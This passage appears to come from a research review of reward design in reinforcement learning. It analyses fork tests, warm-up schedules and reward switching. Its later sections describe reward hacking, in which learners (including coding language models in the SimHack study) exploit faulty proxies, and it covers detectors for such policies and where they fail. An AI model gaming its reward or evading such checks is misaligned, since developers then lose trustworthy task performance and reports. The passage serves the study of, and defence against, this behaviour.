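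The grid also does not show a reliable change of winner over training. At any one horizon, all the cells that meet the criterion have the same winner. The results support the claim that early comparisons can be uninformative, but not that one reward is best early in training and another later.

Wu and colleagues also report that the winner changed among rewards written by a language model, in 87.5% of runs with a lightly curated set of candidates and in 50% with a minimally filtered set. Noise alone could produce such rates. With three equally good candidates and only two checkpoints, the winner would change in two thirds of runs.

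### BallBalance and other tasks

BallBalance has three candidate reward functions: one that favours speed, one based on distance, and one that combines position and speed. The learner does well much sooner in BallBalance than in FrankaCabinet, so the checkpoints are earlier. Each cell shows the winner and the reliability.

| Checkpoint | 50 updates | 100 updates | 200 updates | 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
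| 30 | Speed, 0.75 ✓ | Speed, 0.75 | Speed, 0.50 | Speed, 0.75 ✓ |
| 100 | Speed, 0.50 | Speed, 0.50 | Speed, 0.50 | Speed, 0.50 |
| 300 | Distance, 0.50 | Combined, 0.75 ✓ | Combined, 0.75 ✓ | Combined, 0.50 |
| 500 | Distance, 0.75 ✓ | Distance, 0.75 ✓ | Combined, 0.50 | Combined, 0.50 |

Here the earliest checkpoint is informative at two horizons and the next one at none, which is the opposite of what a threshold would produce. The change of winner is easier to see than in FrankaCabinet, because the speed reward wins all eight comparisons at the first two checkpoints and none of the eight after that. At a horizon of 50, checkpoints 30 and 500 both meet the criterion but have different winners.

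The individual results are weak, however. No cell exceeds a reliability of 0.75, and seven of 16 reach it, when about five would if the candidates were equal. The speed reward's consistent early wins are better evidence than any single result, although they come from only two checkpoints. Training reached the maximum score of 499 with every schedule, so the choice had no effect on peak performance.

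Wu and colleagues found only weak signs of a competence threshold on CartPole and on Ant, a task in which a four-legged robot learns to walk. Every method failed on FrankaCubeStack, a block-stacking task, so there was nothing to rank. The evidence for a threshold therefore comes mainly from one other task.

### More candidates, less certainty about the winner

Wu and colleagues also varied the number of candidates. A hit means that the fork test ranked the best candidate first.

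| Task | Candidates | Hit rate | Best candidate in top three | Rank correlation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrankaCabinet | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 29 min |
| FrankaCabinet | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 48 min |
| FrankaCabinet | 10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 98 min |
| CartPole | 3 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 min |
| CartPole | 5 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 2 min |
| CartPole | 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 3 min |

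The time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, as the formula predicts, but the fall in the hit rate is less certain. Every rate is 0, 0.5 or 1, which is consistent with two trials per row, so a single failed trial may explain the drop from 1.00 to 0.50 on FrankaCabinet.

A decline would make sense, because a larger set contains more near-ties and gives more candidates a chance to win by luck. Choosing the wrong one of two near-duplicates does little harm, though, and rewards from one language model may be especially close. In the Gran Turismo study, Ma and colleagues adjusted the weights of generated rewards to match the best one, and the correlation with it then averaged nearly 1.0. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* likewise notes that later rounds of a search mostly change coefficients.

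With ten candidates on FrankaCabinet, the rank correlation was still 0.91 and the best candidate was always in the top three. On a task like this, a practitioner can use the fork test to make a shortlist and then train the shortlisted candidates for longer. Even a shortlist is unreliable on CartPole, where the best of ten candidates reached the top three only half the time.

### Separating competence from training time

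Wu and colleagues arrange their grids by checkpoint and do not report the learner's success rate at each one. A later checkpoint usually has a better policy, but its critic has also had more training and its actions are often less random. Any of these differences could make a comparison more reliable. The learner can also be weaker at a later checkpoint. In the eight runs with the hand-designed reward on FrankaCabinet, each run's highest score averaged 0.215, but the final scores averaged only 0.022.

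A researcher could separate the effects of competence and training time by training many learners with different seeds and saving them often. Results on FrankaCabinet vary so much between seeds that some learners will differ in competence after equal training, and others will reach the same competence after different amounts of training. The researcher could then run fork tests on four groups of learners, one for each combination of grasp rate (about 1% or 30%) and training time (500 or 2,000 updates). If competence is the cause, reliability should rise with the grasp rate at both training times and change little with training time when the grasp rate is the same.

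Quick and slow learners may differ in other ways, so a direct intervention would be stronger evidence. The researcher could start 30% of a weak learner's episodes with the handle already in its grip. The policy would be the same, but it would now visit the states where the rewards differ. If the fork test becomes reliable, the problem was too few visits to those states.

*Beyond Success Rates* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning from recorded data, partly addresses this issue. It trains a reference agent for a million steps and sets the comparison phases at 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the agent's improvement in success rate. This makes the phases comparable across algorithms and datasets, but later phases still have both a higher success rate and more training.

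The data a learner collects may not be the whole explanation either. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of the language model OLMo-2 7B, one from the end of its initial training and one from 5 billion tokens later, on the same fixed responses with the same random rewards. With responses written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one improved from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the earlier one reached at most 9.5%. Since the data were identical, the difference must come from the learners' internal state. The experiment did not compare candidate rewards, but a similar design could show whether a weak robot learner lacks the right experience or cannot yet learn from it.

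### Evidence from other studies

In *AutoRL Hyperparameter Landscapes*, Mohan, Benjamins and colleagues (2023) compared training settings, such as the learning rate, using a method much like a fork test. In each phase, they started every setting from the same checkpoint. The best settings changed strongly over time for three algorithms on control tasks. This makes a similar effect plausible for rewards, but it is not direct evidence of one.

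Mohan and colleagues selected the policy for the next phase by training every copy to the end, because early performance had proved a poor guide to final performance. *Beyond Success Rates* tested this too but got better results by selecting on performance at the end of each phase, so a longer horizon is evidently not always better.

In language-model experiments, Razin and colleagues found that the best reward to train on changed during training. They used one reward model as the true measure of quality and trained a policy either on it or on less accurate substitutes. In the first couple of epochs, training on a substitute improved true quality faster than training on the true reward. With longer training, the gains from substitutes levelled off sooner and could reverse. An early comparison would have correctly identified the faster reward, but that reward could have been the worse choice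 for a long run.

Some reversals in ranking are only noise. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared a specially trained reward model with an off-the-shelf one by rating the policies that learned from them. The specially trained model led by 577 to 414 at step 450, but trailed by 502 to 542 ten steps later. Averaging several nearby evaluations gives a steadier ranking and takes little extra compute. For their final scores, Mohan and colleagues averaged evaluations at 95%, 97.5% and 100% of training.

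Other results suggest that early rankings are often good enough. Zhang and colleagues warn that early performance may mislead, but they illustrate an early leader levelling off with a schematic drawing rather than measured results. Their simple rules that mostly trained the current leader succeeded, which suggests that early scores were useful on many of those tasks.

*EvoNav* (2026) makes an extreme version of the same assumption. It designs rewards for a robot that moves through crowds and tests them on small policies trained for 8,000 steps before any full run of 10 million. Rewards from the short-run stage led to 92.9% success, and refinement with full runs raised this only to 93.2%, a difference within the uncertainty. Short runs evidently helped find good rewards on this task. The starting reward already includes a term for distance to the goal, so even a weak learner gets useful feedback.

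The study does not establish that short runs rank rewards correctly. It describes a test based on rank correlations, but its evidence is that the scores have similar distributions at each stage. Scores can have the same distribution even when the ranking is reversed, as when three rewards score 80, 85 and 90 after short runs but 90, 85 and 80 after full runs.

If early fork tests are uninformative, a practitioner can also compare rewards on recorded episodes. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient this way to measure, without training a policy, how well a learned reward agrees with a known one. With a recording of a successful grasp, the practitioner can see how two rewards differ after the grasp, even if the current learner has never touched the handle.

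However, such a comparison cannot show whether the learner will improve. Razin and colleagues made a reward that ranked every pair of outputs correctly but gave the outputs nearly equal scores. Policies trained on it improved much more slowly than those trained on rewards that ranked only 59% to 66% of the learner's own output pairs correctly.

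## When to use each reward and how to switch

A fork test shows which reward wins at each checkpoint, but the practitioner still has to decide which reward to train on and for how long. Wu and colleagues propose a rule with three outcomes.

| Result of the fork tests | Decision |
|---|---|
| One reward wins consistently from the first informative checkpoint onwards | Train on that reward throughout |
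| One reward wins early, then another overtakes it and stays ahead | Start with the early winner and switch once the later winner is stable |
| The winner keeps changing, or the margins are negligible | Do not switch |

The last outcome leaves the learner without a chosen reward, and it still has to train on one. Wu and colleagues call for a conservative choice but do not specify which reward is conservative. The reward closest to the real task is a natural default if the learner gets any signal from it.

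### The FrankaCabinet comparison

Wu and colleagues tested two-stage warm-up schedules, in which the learner trains first on a dense reward for coarse progress and then on one that follows the task more closely. On FrankaCabinet, they compared these schedules with direct use, or training on the later reward from the start. They fixed the methods, the eight seeds and the metrics before combining the results. Peak success is the best score at any point in training, and final success is the score at the end.

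| Schedule | Peak success | Final success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use | 0.215 | 0.022 |
| Switch after 50 epochs | 0.389 | 0.163 |
| Switch after 100 epochs | 0.233 | 0.089 |

Switching after 50 epochs gave the best average on both measures, but the results for individual seeds vary widely.

| Seed | Direct use, peak | Switch after 50, peak | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 0.251 | 0.033 | −0.218 |
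| 123 | 0.026 | 0.505 | +0.479 |
| 456 | 0.146 | 0.602 | +0.456 |
| 789 | 0.000 | 0.180 | +0.180 |
| 999 | 0.003 | 0.655 | +0.652 |
| 1234 | 0.602 | 0.380 | −0.222 |
| 2025 | 0.689 | 0.210 | −0.479 |
| 3031 | 0.002 | 0.546 | +0.544 |

The switch did better on five seeds and worse on three. Its clearest benefit is that fewer runs failed outright. Four runs with direct use stayed below 0.05, compared with one with the switch.

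A paired test on the peak scores gave p = 0.305. The test randomly swaps the two labels within each seed, and about three times in ten this produces an average gap at least as large as the measured one. If the true effect is as large as the measured one, a study would need roughly 50 seeds to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

The gap in final success is proportionally larger, about seven to one, but Wu and colleagues report no significance test for it. Even the best schedule lost more than half its peak success by the end of training, so practitioners should save the best checkpoint whichever schedule they choose.

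### Extra training and reward scale

Fork tests require additional training, so Wu and colleagues gave direct use the same amount of additional training to make the comparison fair. They also checked whether the warm-up helps only because the two rewards have different scales.

| Control | Seeds | Peak success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct use with extra training | 8 | 0.339 |
| Direct use, rescaled to match the early reward | 8 | 0.235 |
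| Direct use, with running normalisation | 5 | 0.078 |
| Early reward only | 5 | 0.013 |
| Late reward only | 5 | 0.013 |

Extra training closed about 71% of the gap in peak success, though part of that gain may arise because a longer run has more chances to produce a high score. Extra training did not improve final success, which was 0.019. The evidence for the schedule is therefore stronger for keeping a skill than for learning it.

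Matching the scale raised the peak only from 0.215 to 0.235, so scale alone probably does not explain the schedule's advantage. But with eight seeds, the 95% interval for the rescaled runs is 0.07 to 0.43, which includes the schedule's average.

The "late reward only" control adds little to the evidence that the learner needs both rewards in sequence. Wu and colleagues cite the failure of each reward on its own, but direct use also trains on a later reward alone, and it scored 0.215 while the control scored 0.013. The two may use different rewards, because the set contains two later candidates, or the five seeds may have been unlucky. Wu and colleagues do not explain the difference.

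### Generated rewards and other tasks

Wu and colleagues repeated the FrankaCabinet comparison with two families of rewards written by a language model, using eight seeds for each schedule.

| Family of generated rewards | Direct use, peak | Switch after 50, peak |
|---|---|---|
| Lightly curated | 0.145 | 0.207 |
| Minimally filtered | 0.211 | 0.639 |

They conclude that the best schedule depends on the family. These averages favour the switch in both families, but the gain of 0.06 in the lightly curated family is small compared with the usual spread between seeds, and selecting on three of the seeds favoured direct use there. The size of the gain clearly differs between the families. The less curated family also did better, which may only mean that it happened to contain a good pair of rewards.

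Every schedule reached the maximum score on BallBalance. A warm-up was unnecessary there because the task's own reward is already dense enough to learn from. The schedule could still affect how quickly the learner reaches that score, which the peak score doesn't measure. On CartPole and Ant, Wu and colleagues found no reliable benefit from warm-up.

Training failed on FrankaCubeStack under every schedule. With three seeds per schedule, the highest average peak was 0.0028 and every final score was zero. Too little training is a plausible cause, since Wu and colleagues ran this task on a reduced budget. In the 2022 forum post *Benchmarking `FrankaCubeStack` and `FrankaCabinet` Questions*, a user reported that default training took 264 minutes for FrankaCubeStack and 20 minutes for FrankaCabinet on the same graphics card. The user's trained policies appeared to stack the cubes. The failure is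 therefore not evidence against warm-up in particular, but a practitioner should confirm that at least one reward can teach the task before comparing schedules.

### Three ways to make the switch

Just after the reward changes, the critic still predicts returns under the old one. Suppose the dense reward pays 0.5 per step near the cabinet handle. At γ = 0.99, the critic learns to predict a return of 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 there. If the new reward pays nothing until the cabinet opens, a step between two such states has an estimated advantage of 0 + 0.99 × 50 − 50 = −0.5, so every action near the handle seems worse than expected. Many PPO implementations subtract the batch average from the advantages, which removes the part of this error that all states share but leaves the differences between states.

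Wu and colleagues compared three ways of handling the change.

**Hard switching** replaces the reward and leaves the policy and critic as they are. It is the simplest method, and PPO corrects the critic as training continues.

**Shaping with the old critic** adds γV(s′) − V(s) to the new reward, where V is the critic saved at the switch. In the example, moving from a state valued at 40 to one valued at 50 adds 0.99 × 50 − 40 = 9.5, so the learner is still rewarded for approaching the handle. Like any potential-based shaping, this doesn't change the best policy under the new reward.

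However, this method can increase the critic's error. Shaping lowers the true value of each state by V(s), so if the current policy receives no reward under the new function, the correct prediction near the handle falls from 0 to −50. A critic carried over from before the switch still predicts 50, so its error is 100 instead of 50.

**Critic reset** keeps the policy but replaces the critic with an untrained one. This removes the outdated predictions, but until the new critic has learned, the advantages are noisy and may damage a good policy.

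Wu and colleagues tried each method at three switch times, with eight seeds per combination. The last column gives the largest magnitude of the critic's output, which they use as a sign of instability.

| Switch epoch | Method | Peak success | Final success | Critic peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Hard switch | 0.185 | 0.120 | 0.54 |
| 50 | Old-critic shaping | 0.226 | 0.089 | 1.29 |
| 50 | Critic reset | 0.296 | 0.087 | 2.42 |
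| 500 | Hard switch | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.48 |
| 500 | Old-critic shaping | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.49 |
| 500 | Critic reset | 0.258 | 0.142 | 3.11 |
| 1000 | Hard switch | 0.419 | 0.078 | 1.17 |
| 1000 | Old-critic shaping | 0.310 | 0.127 | 1.21 |
| 1000 | Critic reset | 0.328 | 0.147 | 2.36 |

Wu and colleagues recommend hard switching by default, mainly because it had the best scores in the earlier comparison and a critic peak of only 0.064. In the same comparison, adding old-critic shaping to the switch at 50 lowered peak success from 0.389 to 0.314 and final success from 0.163 to 0.036.

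The grid results favor critic reset. Averaged over the three switch times, reset peaked at 0.29 and finished at 0.13, compared with 0.21 and 0.07 for hard switching and 0.20 and 0.09 for shaping. Its peak also varied much less with the switch time. A large critic output is a reason to watch a run closely, but it matters only if task success falls, which did not happen here. Because the results vary so much, the safest course is to copy the checkpoint at the switch, try hard switching and reset for a few hundred updates each, and keep the better copy.

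The average reward per step also jumps at a switch, by 0.21 at epoch 50 and about 1.23 at epoch 1000 with hard switching. But the highest peak in the grid followed one of the largest jumps, so the size of the jump does not predict how much damage the switch does.

### What the gain owes to the fork tests

The best schedule in the main comparison switches after 50 epochs. But on FrankaCabinet, Wu and colleagues ran no fork tests before checkpoint 500, and the tests first became informative at checkpoint 1000.

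Wu and colleagues count switches in epochs but describe checkpoints only as optimisation steps, so the two numbers may not use the same unit. If an epoch contained more than 20 of those steps, checkpoint 1000 would come before the switch. This is unlikely, because the usual training program for this simulator labels its saved checkpoints by epoch. The running times are also consistent with counting in epochs. A default FrankaCabinet run of 1,500 epochs takes 20 minutes, or 0.8 seconds per epoch. At that rate, the fork tests, which took nearly ten minutes per candidate, would cover about 720 epochs. That is reasonable for tests of a few hundred epochs at several checkpoints, but far too long if the horizon counted single gradient updates. The switch therefore probably came about 950 epochs before the first informative test.

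The rule would not have produced this schedule. Read strictly, it selects one reward for the whole run, because the same reward wins at every informative checkpoint for a given horizon. At the longer horizons that reward is C. If Wu and colleagues used C for direct training, the rule selects the baseline that the schedule beat. A looser reading that also counts the unreliable early winner would switch rewards at around 1000.

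The schedule's results are also less certain than the main comparison suggests. Both experiments included a hard switch at epoch 50 with eight seeds, but its peak success was 0.389 in the first and 0.185 in the second, below the 0.215 for direct use. Chance could explain much of the difference between the experiments, but the critic peak also differed by a factor of eight, so the settings may have differed too. Final success was more consistent, at 0.163 and 0.120, both well above the 0.022 for direct use.

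The results therefore somewhat support a short warm-up, especially for final success, but they do not show that fork tests identified the right moment to switch. The tests may have helped identify a good later reward, although a designer could often do that by reading the task description. Waiting until the tests are informative has slightly better support, since in the operator grid a switch at 1000 beat direct use on both measures with all three methods. But the results at 50, 500 and 1000 show no clear pattern, so they do not establish 1000 as the right time either.

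A fork test could also miss the early benefit of a warm-up. Fifty epochs of dense reward may bring the arm closer to the handle without producing any successes, and a test scored on success would show no progress. Scoring the copies on an intermediate measure, such as how often the arm touches the handle, might reveal the benefit earlier. To find out what the tests contribute, a researcher could compare switching when fork tests indicate it with switching at a fixed time and at a random time, using the same total training for each.

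### Waiting until the task is learned

Independent evidence on timing comes from a different kind of two-stage training. Freitag, Åkesson and Haghir Chehreghani (2026), in *Decoupling Task and Behavior*, first trained simulated robots on the task alone and then added terms for qualities such as smooth movement. The full reward is

r = (1 − w) × task reward + w × behaviour reward

with w at zero in the first stage. A robot that faces penalties for effort from the start may learn to stay still before it ever discovers the task.

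On four robot-arm tasks with w = 0.25, average success rose from 62.1% with the full reward throughout to 97.6% with two stages. On a mobile robot, it rose from 52.4% to 65.8%. But at w = 0.75, success on the robot-arm tasks fell to nearly zero with both approaches. Freitag and colleagues also cite an earlier truck-driving study by Pathare and colleagues, who found a three-stage version largely ineffective.

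They compared fixed switches at 250,000, 500,000 and 1,000,000 steps with three automatic rules:

- switch when the task reward passes a threshold
- switch when the policy scores well enough according to the critic
- switch when the task reward stops rising.

Of the switching rules, switching at 250,000 steps did worst, though still better than using the full reward throughout. The other rules performed about equally well, so exactly when the switch happened mattered little once the learner had mastered the task. On one swimming task, the two threshold rules never triggered a switch because the learner did not reach the required level.

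Freitag and colleagues chose the plateau rule for their main experiments because it needs no task-specific threshold. The rule also requires the task reward to exceed 1.5 times that of a random policy, to avoid mistaking an untrained learner for one that has finished learning. Anyone who copies this condition should check the sign of the reward, because if a random policy earns −2, the requirement is −3, which the learner meets before training starts.

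Gradual transitions over up to 200,000 steps did slightly better than abrupt ones. In a test with only two seeds, resetting the networks at the switch temporarily lowered performance, but final performance was similar. Abrupt changes may be safer here than on FrankaCabinet because the task reward remains part of the full reward. The algorithms also store both parts of the reward with past experience, so they can recalculate the total and keep learning from old data. PPO can't do this because it discards its data after each round.

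The first stage has a different purpose in each study, which would explain the apparent conflict between these results and the success of a switch after only 50 epochs. Freitag and colleagues use the first stage to teach the whole task, so the learner needs to finish it. On FrankaCabinet, the first reward only starts the learner toward the right behavior, and training on it for too long may teach habits that the learner has to unlearn under the later reward.

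### Reducing the guidance as success rises

A schedule can also change the weight of a reward continuously. Chowdhury, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *LAGEA*, add shaping to a sparse task reward and reduce it as a robot arm improves. After each episode, a model that can interpret images writes a short analysis of what went wrong. The system turns this analysis and the distance to the goal into a shaping reward between −1 and 1, with the weight

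ρ = ρ_min + (ρ_max − ρ_min)(1 − P)

where P is an estimate of progress from 0 to 1. P is the larger of two numbers, a moving average of the success rate and the square of the share of recent steps that moved towards the goal. The shaping applies only at steps where the task has not yet succeeded.

Suppose ρ_min is 0.1 and ρ_max is 0.5. A learner that never succeeds and moves towards the goal on 30% of steps has P = 0.09 and a weight of 0.46. If it moves towards the goal on 90% of steps but still never succeeds, P is 0.81 and the weight falls to 0.18, the same as for a learner with 81% success. The formula can therefore remove most of the help from a learner that reliably gets close but cannot finish the task.

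| Tasks | Sparse reward only | Best earlier method | LaGEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World, fixed goals | 37.0% | 76.0% | 80.0% |
| Meta-World, random goals | 49.8% | 64.6% | 70.4% |
| Fetch | 34.2% | 44.2% | 51.7% |

Chowdhury and colleagues describe the gain on the Fetch tasks as a 17% absolute improvement, but it is 7.5 percentage points, or 17% in relative terms. The success rate also fell when they removed the adaptive weight. LaGEA still scored 0% on inserting a peg, so fading the guidance does not help if the guidance never leads to success.

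LaGEA needs no fork tests, which saves compute, but it relies on the shaping being useful early in training. A wrong shaping reward would have the most influence when the learner is weakest. The usual guarantee for potential-based shaping does not apply, because LaGEA passes the shaping terms through a bounding function, changes their weight during training and drops them on success.

### Waiting for the scorer

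The dense reward may need time to become reliable. *ARCO* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small language model to answer questions by searching for passages, and a second model to score each step. For the first few epochs, the first model receives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The step scores replace this reward at a preset epoch, after the second model has had time to adjust to the first model's current behaviour.

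This schedule goes from sparse to dense, the reverse of a robot's warm-up. It can start with a sparse reward because both models first train on examples from stronger models. Before reinforcement learning, the learner already answered 12.6% to 60.8% of questions correctly, depending on the dataset and model, so it had successes to learn from.

The scorer learns to make the step scores of each episode add up to the final outcome. If the sums are exact, a wrong answer cannot earn a higher total than a correct one. But the total does not determine which steps deserve the credit. In a successful three-step episode with an outcome of 1, the scores could be 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, or 0.9, 0.9 and −0.8.

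Tian and colleagues found evidence of this weakness by measuring how often a step from a successful episode scored higher than one from a failed episode. It did so 82% to 87% of the time for final answers but only 58% to 65% of the time for searches, where chance is 50% for both. Dense scores are most useful for searches, since the outcome already shows whether the answer was right.

ARCO's share of correct answers was 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than the best competing method's in all six combinations of dataset and model. Tian and colleagues did not test the delay separately, so its contribution is unknown. The scorer may also not be ready by a fixed epoch. A practitioner could instead wait until the step scores predict the outcomes of new episodes well enough, checking searches and answers separately.

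### Step rewards that depend on success

Another way to tie guidance to competence is to reward intermediate steps only if the episode succeeds. A learner that completes these steps but never finishes the task then gets no reward for them. But as with any sparse reward, a learner that never succeeds gets no guidance.

In DoorKey, this condition would make the key and door bonuses mostly useless. An agent early in training that opens the door but misses the goal would earn the same as one that stands still. The bonuses would also not distinguish one success from another, because every successful episode includes both steps. Conditional rewards are more useful for qualities that vary between successes, such as how gently a robot arm touches an object. They should have an upper limit, or the agent may delay success to collect more of them.

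Based on experience with language models, *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) recommends first giving partial credit if the reward stays at zero. If the learner later exploits a reward with several components, it recommends making the reward depend on a correct result.

The change need not be abrupt. If b is a step bonus and S is 1 for a successful episode and 0 otherwise, the reward can be

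b × (λ + (1 − λ)S)

At λ = 1, the learner receives the bonus in every episode, and at λ = 0 only in successful ones. Lowering λ as the success rate rises guides the learner early in training and later removes the incentive to collect bonuses without finishing. The program can calculate S only when the episode ends. λ should change slowly enough for the critic to adjust.

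## Rewards that fail as the learner gets stronger

Tests with a weak learner can rank rewards wrongly because the learner rarely reaches the behaviour on which they differ. A stronger learner may find behaviour that earns high reward but does the task badly, and more training then makes its performance on the task worse. A reward can therefore pass every check early in training and fail later, even if its code hasn't changed.

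### Nine faulty rewards

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained learners of different strength on the same faulty rewards. They chose true rewards for four simulated environments and wrote nine proxies, which are plausible but inaccurate substitutes. They then scored the resulting policies on both the proxy and the true rewards.

The main experiments varied the number of parameters in the policy and critic networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000. The last two columns show whether the true reward fell as the networks grew and whether behaviour changed suddenly when it did.

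| Environment | Fault in the proxy | True reward fell | Sudden change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Weak penalty for acceleration | No | No |
| Traffic | Weak penalty for changing lanes | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Average speed replaces commuting time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes | Yes |
| COVID-19 policy | Weak penalty for harm to health | No | No |
| COVID-19 policy | Political cost left out | Yes | Yes |
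| Riverraid (Atari game) | Too little weight on smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Added penalty for shooting | No | No |
| Insulin dosing | Health risk replaces cost | Yes | No |

In one traffic task, the learner controls cars that join a motorway, and the proxy reward is average speed. Small networks learn to merge while slowing the other traffic slightly. Above a certain size, networks learn to stop the joining cars instead. This raises average speed, because most cars are already on the motorway, but it also raises average commuting time, because the stopped cars never arrive. Nothing in the smaller networks' results indicated that this change would occur.

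Pan and colleagues varied the learner's strength through the size of the network, the length of training, the precision of the actions and the accuracy of the observations. In Riverraid, with the proxy that put too little weight on smooth movement, the true reward did not fall as the networks grew, but with longer training it rose and then fell. A reward that is safe for a larger network may therefore still fail with longer training.

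The count of five failures depends on which reward is treated as the true one. In the insulin task, larger networks lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin. This is a failure only if the patient cares more about the cost of insulin than about health risk.

The faulty proxies would have looked reasonable in a simple correlation test. Across 30 episodes per policy, proxy and true reward were clearly positively correlated in most cases, even late in training. But this test only compares episodes from the same policy, so the correlation can stay high while training makes the policy's behaviour worse overall.

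### Detecting the change without the true reward

Pan and colleagues also tested whether a program could find the bad policies without access to the true reward. Each of their three detectors compares a new policy's action probabilities with those of a trusted policy of moderate performance, in the states that the new policy visits, and flags large differences. Two detectors average the difference over an episode, using different measures of distance, and the third takes the range of the difference.

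Each score below is the probability that a detector rates a random problematic policy as more suspicious than a random acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%.

| Task and fault | Mean, Jensen-Shannon | Mean, Hellinger | Range, Hellinger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, wrong weights | 81.0% | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured in one place | 74.6% | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, speed replaces commuting time | 52.7% | 55.4% | 71.4% |
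| Bottleneck, wrong weights | 88.9% | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| COVID-19, political cost left out | 45.2% | 59.5% | 88.1% |

Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and a practitioner would not know in advance which one to use. The samples are also small, with only seven problematic and three acceptable policies in the first row, so 81.0% means 17 correct pairs out of 21. More fundamentally, a policy can differ from the trusted one because it is better. Practitioners can therefore use detectors like these to select policies for human review, but not to replace that review.

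### What a sample of policies cannot prove

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is safe however hard a learner optimises it. If J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under two reward functions, the pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. The theorem covers tasks with finitely many states and actions, where every state is reachable and the reward depends only on the current step. It applies to the set of all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, based only on the current state. On this set, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return.

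The reason is that a policy's return is a weighted sum of rewards, each weighted by how often the policy collects it. Small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in every direction the environment allows. If two reward functions never disagree about which of these shifts are improvements, they must rank all policies the same way. The result also holds for any set of policies that contains all small changes to some policy, such as the set of all policies close to the best one, so ignoring bad policies does not help.

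One of the study's examples is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each room cleaned, and the proxy reward is 1 for each room except the kitchen. If the robot either always or never cleans each room, there are eight policies, and the two rewards never rank any two of them in opposite orders. They can do so if the robot is allowed to choose at random. Always cleaning only the attic scores 1 under both rewards, while cleaning the attic 90% of the time and the kitchen every time scores 0.9 under the proxy and 1.9 under the true reward. The first policy is therefore better under the proxy but worse under the true reward, a conflict that a test of all eight fixed policies would have missed.

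Agreement on a sample of policies cannot certify a candidate reward. Unless the candidate ranks all policies as the task does, or gives them all the same return, it conflicts with the true reward somewhere outside the sample. Any test uses a finite sample, and Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies containing at least two different behaviours, some reward function avoids all conflict with the true one without ranking the policies identically. In a later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse explains that this exception is unlikely to help in practice because it relies on a tiny change to the true reward. Potential-based shaping of the task's own reward avoids conflict because it shifts every policy's return by the same amount.

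The theorem does not show that training will find the conflict or that the harm will be large. A robot that maximises the cleaning proxy still cleans two rooms. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) therefore proposed a less strict definition. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states it, a proxy that correlates with the true reward under a reference policy is hackable if

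J(best policy for the proxy) < J(reference policy)

where J is the true return. By this standard, the cleaning proxy is safe relative to a robot that cleans each room half the time, which earns 1.5. The definition also suggests a practical test, which is to compare each new policy with a saved one that people have already reviewed.

### Predicting when hacking takes over

Since a sample cannot rule out hacking, a forecast of when it will start would be useful. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, predict this for language models that learn to write code. They define the onset as the first training step at which at least half of the model's answers are hacks. Their simulator needs:

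- records of a few earlier training runs in the same environment
- a label for every answer in them (correct, hacking or other)
- answers from the new model before training, to estimate how often it gives each kind
- the training plan, including the order of prompts, the learning rate and the number of answers per prompt.

The new run must draw on the same pool of prompts. For each prompt, SimHack stores the probabilities of the three kinds of answer. It draws a batch of simulated answers, estimates which ones training would reinforce, and adjusts the probabilities for all prompts, because a loophole learned on one problem can spread to others. It fits the size of these adjustments to the earlier runs. Repeating the simulation 100 times gives a range of possible onsets.

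Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then predicted the onset for a model with 4 billion parameters under eight training plans and compared the predictions with real runs.

| Basis of the prediction | Relative error of the median onset | Rank correlation across plans |
|---|---|---|
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |
| Five real runs of each plan | 23.5% | 0.67 |

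Under one plan, both methods had an error of exactly zero, probably because no run reached the onset and Deng and colleagues record the onset of such runs as the last training step. Excluding that plan raises SimHack's overall error to 12.9% and the other method's to 26.9%, so SimHack is still more accurate.

The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator can save compute after about three plans. Deng and colleagues also used it to choose four prompt orders, which delayed the onset of hacking by 96.6% on average compared with four standard orders. The rate of hacking before training predicted the onset poorly.

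A new candidate reward usually lacks most of these inputs. No earlier runs have used it, and its exploits can't be labelled until someone finds them. Runs on a previous version are a poor substitute because the new version reinforces different behaviour. A robot task also has no fixed list of prompts. The figures in the table come from a single known loophole, and the study's second loophole, also in coding, appears only in an example. SimHack is therefore better suited to choosing how to train on an established reward than to approving a new one.

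### A window of usefulness

A reward can be useful only within a certain range of learner competence. A weaker learner cannot yet learn from it, and a stronger one can exploit its faults. In FrankaCabinet, a dense reward for approaching the handle would be useful only at low competence, while a reward for opening the cabinet would become useful at a higher level. A warm-up schedule works best if the learner can learn from the second reward before it can exploit the first. Some rewards, such as the DoorKey bonus for stepping forward, are not useful at any level of competence.

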